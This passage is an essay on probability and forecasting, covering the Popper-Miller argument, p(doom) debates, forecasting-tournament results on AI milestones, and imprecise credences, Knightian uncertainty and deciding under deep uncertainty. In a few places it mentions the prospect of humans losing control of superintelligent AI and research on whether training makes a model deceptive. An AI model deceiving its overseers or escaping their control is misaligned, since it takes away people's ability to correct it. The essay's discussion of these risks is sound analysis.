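After someone learns E, "not-E" is no longer possible, so the probability of "H or not-E" is just P(H | E). The change is therefore

P(H | E) − 1 + P(E)(1 − P(H | E)) = −(1 − P(H | E))(1 − P(E))

Neither bracket can be negative, so the probability of "H or not-E" cannot rise. It falls unless E was already certain or makes H certain.

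A fair die makes a good example. Let H be "six" and E be "even".

| Statement | Faces that make it true | Before | After learning "even" |
|---|---|---|---|
| H: "six" | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| H or E: "six or even" | 2, 4, 6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| H or not-E: "six or odd" | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| "More than three" | 4, 5, 6 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The probability of "six or even" rises by 1/2 and that of "six or odd" falls by 1/3, which together equal the rise of 1/6 for "six". Popper and Miller concluded that the evidence supports only the part of H that it entails, and that this support is deductive.

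The algebra is right, but "H or not-E" doesn't contain everything that H says beyond E, as the last row of the table shows. "More than three" follows from "six", but not from "even" (the number could be two) or from "six or odd" (it could be one). So it goes beyond the evidence without belonging to the part that Popper and Miller isolated, and the evidence raises its probability. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* reports that philosophers have almost uniformly rejected the split, mainly for this reason. In 1987 Popper and Miller admitted the facts but replied that the critics' examples all involve some logical overlap between hypothesis and evidence. They also challenged the critics to define the excess content better. The challenge is fair, but the proof still depends on Popper and Miller's own definition being right.

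Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, objected to the other half of the argument. Suppose two people consider the same H and E, and learning E lowers each person's credence in "H or not-E" by 0.2. The first person's credence in H rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while the second's falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Deduction can't account for this difference, because the logical relations between H and E are the same in both cases. The difference comes from "H or E", in which the first person's credence rises by 0.3 and the second's by only 0.1 because their priors differ.

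The theorem also doesn't stop people from making predictions. With Carnap's preferred prior, seeing two black ravens raises the credence that the third is black from 1/2 to 3/4. The credence in "the third is black, or the first two weren't both black" falls from 11/12 to 3/4, as the theorem requires, but somebody who wants to know about the third raven has no reason to mind this fall. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026), however, regards the fall as a defect and offers a non-Bayesian method that avoids it for some hypotheses.

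### Forecasting discoveries

Deutsch gave a separate argument about the future to the podcaster Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*. The future of civilisation depends on what people will discover, and nobody can know today what they will discover tomorrow, because knowing it would mean they had already discovered it. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 could not have included nuclear power. Even if a magician had told her about it, she couldn't have known that an environmental movement would turn people against it, so she might have concluded that carbon dioxide would never build up in the atmosphere.

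Walker asked about Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Deutsch rejected using such estimates, even to set priorities. He made an exception where a good explanation yields the probability. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, because they know how asteroids move. He doesn't think they can do the same for objects from the far edge of the solar system or beyond.

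Deutsch's argument is convincing about the content of a discovery, since nobody could have described a reactor in 1900. But "somebody will find a major new source of energy by 1950" doesn't describe a reactor, and a person in 1900 could have given it a credence, perhaps by counting how often people had found new sources before. Likewise, a mathematician in October 2026 could have estimated the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year without knowing any of the proof. Deutsch himself made a claim about what unknown discoveries will do when he told Walker that more knowledge, especially fundamental knowledge, will protect civilisation from dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

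The consequences of a discovery are much harder to predict without knowing its content. The forecaster of 1900 who bet on a new energy source would still not have known that it could destroy cities. Deutsch's argument is therefore a much bigger problem for forecasts of extinction than for forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Extinction depends on what the new systems are like and on whether anyone discovers how to control them.

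### Refusing to give a number

In a 2024 debate, Liron Shapira, a Bayesian who is very worried about AI, asked Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani for their p(doom). Chugg and Masrani, podcasters with a background in machine learning who follow Popper and Deutsch, both refused. Chugg said that any number he gave would be a gut feeling that changed from day to day and that he wouldn't bet on. If one expert gives nuclear annihilation a chance of 1 in 10 and another gives it 1 in 50, they will ask each other for reasons and argue about missiles and incentives. Chugg thinks the numbers add nothing to that argument, so the experts may as well skip them.

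Masrani was happy to rate the strength of a belief on a scale from 1 to 10, but he wouldn't call the rating a probability. He complained that Ord puts a figure of about 1 in 10 for AI next to figures for volcanoes drawn from the geological record, as though they were the same kind of thing. Shapira answered that non-Bayesians might discuss the risk of nuclear annihilation in private and agree that it was too close for comfort. He thought a range such as 1% to 20% was a natural translation of that phrase.

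Chugg is right that a number alone shouldn't persuade anybody. But governments have to divide money between asteroids and AI, and whoever does this compares the two risks, with or without numbers. Masrani made such a comparison when he put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse. A listener can infer roughly how likely he thinks AI doom is, but his estimate would be easier to criticise if he stated it as, say, "less than one in a million".

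In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made a more moderate case. They object to governments basing costly policies on estimates of AI existential risk, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. They don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events.

Forecasters can justify a probability with a reference class, a set of similar past events whose frequency they can count. Insurers do this for drivers, and a different data set might change their estimates by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

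A good theory can take the place of a reference class. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nothing comparable exists for AI. A reader of the essay added that the asteroid estimate describes what happens if people do nothing, whereas AI won't exist unless people build it, and companies already try to make it controllable because customers want that. So it isn't clear what AI risk "without mitigation" would mean.

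The remaining basis is the forecaster's own judgement. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had months to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too close to zero to see on the chart.

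Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle who is right, because the usual scores barely penalize overestimates of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first will score better, one would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score, which is the average squared error.

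Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects them separately. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either score. If the questions are all about events with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand are enough. The error is therefore detectable, although a thousand questions about other kinds of rare events might have little bearing on AI.

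Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. As another reader noted, this is a confident forecast about the same unprecedented event, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no reference class for it.

### How the AI forecasts turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor do approve of forecasting AI milestones, and some of the tournament's milestones have now come due. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported on the first 38 of its 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the average probabilities that they had given to the results that actually occurred:

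| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same people overestimated progress in green technology. Over all the questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individuals' forecasts, but neither beat a rule that extended the current trend. An earlier experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that machine learning researchers had improved by the experiment's second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate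 progress.

More recent forecasts have erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves very quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported slightly earlier dates than before and somewhat more confidence in them.

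The group changed its mind sharply in November, mainly because of a report by METR. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from it that AI had sped up AI progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its past rate. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They now think AI that is better at research than the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks.

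Part of this revision was ordinary conditionalization. They kept their old model, discarded the simulated futures that didn't contain the speed-up, and got a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. But they also took the surprise as a sign that something was wrong with the model, and checked its date against simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

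This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who was sure that AI would improve slowly, but it is much less useful for judging the risk of extinction. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so we can't choose between 3% and 0.38% by checking who predicted the benchmarks better. Humanity's survival since 2022 doesn't help either. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the 3% estimate implies a 99.85% chance of surviving the first four years, and the 0.38% estimate implies 99.98%.

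Milestones can still change a p(doom) indirectly. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving a 10% chance to extremely powerful AI this century and a 3.8% chance to extinction if it arrives. If she raises the 10% to 90% because of recent progress, her p(doom) becomes about 3.4%, which is higher than the experts' median. She might also raise the 3.8% a little, since faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control such systems. But good scores on benchmark forecasts are weak evidence that she can judge whether people would succeed in controlling them, which is a different question from how soon they will arrive.

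## When one number is too precise: Knightian uncertainty and imprecise probabilities

A person who has read the arguments about AI and extinction may be unable to settle on 3%, 0.38% or any other probability. Bayesian epistemology requires her to have one anyway. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1920s that evidence can be too thin to justify a single number, and some have developed alternatives.

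### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight wanted to explain why competing firms make profits at all. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. A firm that knows how often buildings like its warehouse burn down can insure the warehouse, and the premium becomes an ordinary cost. Profit, in his theory, comes from decisions made under uncertainty that nobody can measure.

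Knight distinguished three kinds of probability. An a priori probability comes from equally likely cases, as with a die. A statistical probability comes from counting instances, such as fires in similar buildings. The third kind is an estimate, which is all a manufacturer has when he wonders whether to enlarge his factory, because his situation is so unusual that there are no similar cases to count. People now call this last situation Knightian uncertainty.

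Knight didn't deny that the manufacturer has a degree of belief. The manufacturer estimates how the expansion will turn out, then estimates how far to trust his own judgement, and acts on both. Knight thought such estimates differed from statistical probabilities in degree, since hardly anything is completely unique, but he claimed that they aren't objective probabilities. A Bayesian can accept this claim, because a credence doesn't have to be an objective probability.

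John Maynard Keynes, who published his own book on probability in the same year, distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the evidence (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Suppose someone has seen a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and has never seen a second coin tossed. Her credence in heads may be 1/2 for both, although she knows far more about the first coin.

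Bayesians reply that her two credences would respond differently to new evidence. If she started with equal credence in every possible bias, one more head would move her credence in heads from 0.5 to about 0.505 for the first coin, while one head would move it from 0.5 to 0.667 for the second. This answers Keynes's point about weight, but it gives her no reason to prefer a bet on the first coin, as many people do.

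### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg turned this preference into a problem for Bayesian decision theory. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins:

| Winning colours | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
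| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Let r, b and y be a person's credences in the three colours. If she maximises her expected winnings, her first choice means that r is greater than b. Her second means that b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r, and no credences fit both choices.

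A Bayesian can say that these people are making a mistake, or that they suspect a trick. Whoever offers a bet on black may know that there are few black balls, and a person with precise credences can allow for that. A bettor who can choose her colour can also make the unknown proportion irrelevant. If she tosses a fair coin and bets on black after heads and yellow after tails, her chance of winning is exactly 1/3 whatever the mix of black and yellow balls. She can't do this if somebody else fixes the colour, and then it isn't obviously irrational for her to prefer the bet whose odds she knows.

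### Sets of credences

In the theory of imprecise probability, a person's state of belief is a set of credence functions. Philosophers often compare the set to a committee. Each member has a precise credence in every proposition, obeys the probability axioms and updates by Bayes' rule. For Ellsberg's urn, the committee could have 61 members, one for each possible number of black balls. Their credences in black range from 0 to 2/3, and so do their credences in yellow, but every member has a credence of 2/3 that the ball is black or yellow. The set therefore contains more information than the two ranges do.

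The theory still requires each member of the committee to obey the probability axioms and update by conditionalization, so it still assumes perfect logic and a fixed list of possibilities. It drops the requirements that a person assign one number to each proposition and that, for any two bets, she either prefer one or value them equally. If she valued bets on red and black equally, adding a cent to the prize for black would make her prefer black, but if her committee is divided, she might still prefer neither bet.

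Evidence can bring the members of the set together, just as it can bring together people with different priors. But a range from 0 to 1 never narrows, because however strong the evidence is, some members started too close to 0 for it to move them far. Peter Walley, who wrote an influential book on imprecise probability, accepted this as a consequence of complete ignorance and noted that slightly narrower ranges do allow learning. Someone then has to choose both endpoints, which raises the problem of the priors again.

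### Dilation

Evidence can also make the members disagree more, which is called dilation. In an example the philosopher Roger White gave in 2010, you know nothing about whether a statement X is true, so your credence in it ranges from 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether X is true paints over the markings on a fair coin. They write "X" on the heads side if X is true and "not X" if it is false, and put the other label on the tails side. They toss the coin and you see "X". You have now learned that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true.

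Your credence in heads was 1/2. A committee member whose credence in X is x had credence x/2 that the coin would land heads with "X" showing, and credence 1/2 that "X" would show, so her new credence in heads is x. Since x ranges from 0 to 1 across the committee, so does your new credence in heads. If you had seen "not X", each member would have moved to 1 − x, which also ranges from 0 to 1. You knew before looking that either result would replace your precise credence with this full range, yet neither seems to be evidence about the coin.

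James Joyce, a philosopher who defends imprecise credences, replies that most of the members do learn something from the result. A member who is 90% sure of X rightly becomes 90% sure of heads when she sees "X", and 10% sure when she sees "not X". These average to 1/2, her starting credence. The members' credences spread out because they disagree about which way the evidence points. Most members also end up with a different credence in heads depending on the result, even though the committee's range is the same either way. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, add that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories.

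Joyce's reply explains why dilation happens, but dilation can still cost you money. Suppose you can pay $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the coin landed heads. Before you look, the expected gain is $10. Afterwards, the members' estimates range from a loss of $40 to a gain of $60, and if you decide by the worst estimate, you refuse the ticket. You would do better to buy it before looking, and might even pay a few dollars to avoid seeing the coin. This conflicts with the principle that you should always delay a decision if you can first learn something relevant for free, which Pedersen and Wheeler call Good's Principle in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*.

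### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) rejects ranges as credences because he finds no acceptable rule for acting on them. He grants that ranges are tempting. If a stranger pulls toothpaste, a live jellyfish and more toothpaste out of a bag, it seems silly to have an exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste.

Suppose a person who cares only about money knows she will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. If she takes both, she gains $5 for certain. If her credence in H is p, her expected gain in dollars is 15 − 25p from A and 25p − 10 from B. A is worth taking if p is below 0.6 and B if p is above 0.4, so anyone with a single credence takes at least one of them.

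Now suppose her credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Her committee disagrees about both bets, since A's expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and B's from −$7.50 to $10. If she may refuse any bet that divides the committee, she may refuse both. That would be a Dutch book in reverse, because she would pass up a sure gain.

Elga considers several repairs. The bettor could use the midpoint of her range, but then she must value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is as precise as the credence she was trying to avoid. Refusing A could remove the members of her committee that favored accepting it. But then her opinion changes without any evidence, and by the same reasoning putting on a rain poncho would make her more confident of rain. She could also plan to take B if she refuses A. Elga objects that B offers her the same payoffs whether or not she was offered A, so the earlier offer shouldn't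 affect her choice about B.

Isaac Levi, one of the main developers of the theory, had already accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, and Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend a similar view. In *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), Moss argues that decisions spread over time, like this one, are evidence for imprecise credences. Chandler answered more directly by showing that at least one version of the imprecise theory rules out refusing both bets, which Elga acknowledged in an erratum.

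A person who guards against the worst case gets the $5 if she looks ahead. If she takes A, she will also take B, because the two together gain $5 for certain, while A alone has an expected loss of $5 according to one member of her range. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because B alone has an expected loss of $7.50 according to another member. Taking A therefore leads to a sure $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so she takes A. Elga's bets are a problem for some decision rules and not for ranges as such, although a person with a range does need a decision rule.

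### Deciding with a range

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and is certain to avert a loss of 100 units, which would otherwise happen with probability p. It is worth buying if p is above 1%. If a government's credence ranges from 0.1% to 10%, the expected loss is between 0.1 and 10 units, and the committee is divided. What the government does depends on the further rule it adopts:

| Rule | Decision | Cost of the rule |
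|---|---|---|
| Require only what every member favours | Free to buy or not | It gives no guidance when the members disagree |
| Guard against the worst case | Buy, at any price up to 10 units | Only the most pessimistic member counts |
| Use the midpoint | Buy, since the midpoint is 5.05% | It brings back a single number, and the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1%, where buying and not buying are equally good |
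| Minimise the largest possible regret | Buy, since buying wastes at most 0.9 units and not buying could cost 9 | Adding a third option can reverse the choice between the first two |

Whether guarding against the worst case favors precaution depends on where the uncertainty is. Suppose the precaution is a pause in AI development, which might cause a loss of anywhere from 1 to 20 units by delaying new medicines. The worst case is now a loss of 20 units with the pause and 10 without it, so following the same rule means not pausing. Anyone can therefore reverse the decision by thinking of a bad enough side effect.

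In a thesis defending imprecise probabilities, Bradley concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult. That seems right, although a range of probabilities still settles some decisions. In the original example, the precaution is worth taking on every probability in the range if it costs less than 0.1 units, and on none of them if it costs more than 10.

### Belief and plausibility

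Andrew Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a related method to policymakers. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. "Belief" in rolling a star measures the evidence for it, and is 1/6 because you know of one star. "Plausibility" is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, and is 4/6 because you know of two blank sides. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

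Lohn writes an expert's opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it, and ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He calculates a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. Two experts could then both say 25%, one meaning 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and the other meaning 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The first has a lot of evidence and thinks catastrophe fairly implausible, while the second knows next to nothing and can hardly rule it out.

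This could explain part of the disagreement about AI. In one forecasting study, a sceptical group put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both groups may have seen equally strong evidence for catastrophe, 0.0005 on Lohn's scale. The sceptics would then have seen strong evidence against it (0.4995), and the concerned group very little (0.0015). If so, the two groups should argue about the evidence against catastrophe. Lohn grants that nobody knows whether this is what they meant, because nobody asked them. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

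These are good questions, but the arithmetic depends on choices much like the choice of a prior. When ignorance is 0.996, Lohn's formula leaves it out and gets 25% from the remaining 0.004, while splitting the ignorance evenly would give about 50%. The problem is worse when combining experts. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined belief is 0.32. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the combined belief is 0.042 under one standard rule and 0.03 under another. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful when they read the same papers. Lohn calls the variety of results an important shortcoming. He says he aims to communicate risk better, and he doesn't claim that the new numbers will be more accurate.

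### Outcomes that nobody has listed

Every member of a committee works from the same list of possibilities, so a wider range of probabilities doesn't help with a possibility that isn't on it. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think this is the main difficulty with AI. Knight's manufacturer knows what it would mean for his factory to fail, but many harms from AI may be ones nobody has thought of.

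Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". They propose to move events out of the last category by having one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and damage of each. An agency would publish the results, and the two groups would start again. Their model is a US government programme's question to insurers about what they would lose if a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium went off at a certain street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a certain Tuesday.

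Such detail makes the damage easier to estimate, because underwriters can look up which buildings they insure nearby, but it makes the probability harder to estimate. The chance of a bomb on that corner at that hour is practically zero, so an underwriter has to decide which other bombs count as the same event. The insurance programme mainly asked for estimates of losses, which avoids this problem. Repeating the process will lengthen the list of known dangers, but nobody can tell from the list how many dangers are still missing from it.

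### Reporting deep uncertainty

Some people include unknown possibilities in the credences they state, and others don't. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo says he thinks this difference causes many fruitless arguments. For example, one person says her credence in an AI catastrophe is 90%, meaning she sees hardly any way for humanity to survive. Another replies that nobody can predict the future that well, and they never discuss her reasons. Ngo advises her to describe her model ("I see very few plausible paths to survival") or to say that 90% leaves out Knightian uncertainty.

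If people want numbers, Ngo suggests the form "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty". He admits that people often add Z to whichever side doesn't have the burden of proof. Someone who reports 20% doom, 10% survival and 70% Knightian uncertainty could then have a p(doom) of 20% or 90%, depending on which side has that burden.

One commenter pointed out that doubting a pessimistic model is reassuring only if your estimate without the model is reassuring. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability of doom and you trust the model only half. If your estimate without it is 1%, your credence in doom is 45.5%, and if that estimate is 50%, your credence is 70%. This calculation is ordinary Bayesian averaging, so Ngo's Knightian uncertainty isn't the unmeasurable kind that Knight described.

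*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2023), argues that total uncertainty about an outcome is no reason to expect a good one. Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or of fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that we should "take the plunge". If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would conclude that we were safe just because we didn't know what was going to happen. Past frequencies don't help, because people can choose which ones to count. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed humanity, but by Alexander's count more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times.

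Alexander is right about this, but he also says that a totally uncertain statement should get a probability of 50%. This applies the principle of indifference, which gives different probabilities depending on how one lists the possibilities. Total ignorance supports neither 0 nor 50%, and Alexander reached his own figure of 33% by thinking about the arguments.

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* concludes that p(doom) is the wrong tool altogether. In 1662 John Graunt used London's death records to estimate that 36 of every 100 children died before the age of six, and anyone could check his figure against the next year's records. The essay argues that no such check could correct a p(doom) of 30%, because if humanity survives, the forecaster can point to the other 70%. Epidemiologists could check their models of COVID against actual deaths. Researchers can test whether a certain kind of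 training makes an AI model deceptive, but no tested theory turns such results into a probability of extinction.

The missing theory is a serious problem. The argument about a single outcome is weaker, because one outcome can't refute a 30% chance of rain either. Forecasters test such probabilities across many forecasts, and the essay is right that p(doom) has no suitable group of forecasts. But the essay also calls a p(doom) of zero impossible to justify, so it treats some of these numbers as worse than others. It also assumes that Bayesian credences must be precise, which is the only requirement we drop by using a set of credences.

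According to the essay, institutions can manage without a number by funding a mix of approaches, choosing cheap and reversible measures, and waiting for observable milestones before spending more. This works for precautions that are worthwhile across the whole range of reasonable credences, but it doesn't settle whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile at a credence of 10% and wasteful at 0.1%. A long pause in AI development could easily be such a precaution.
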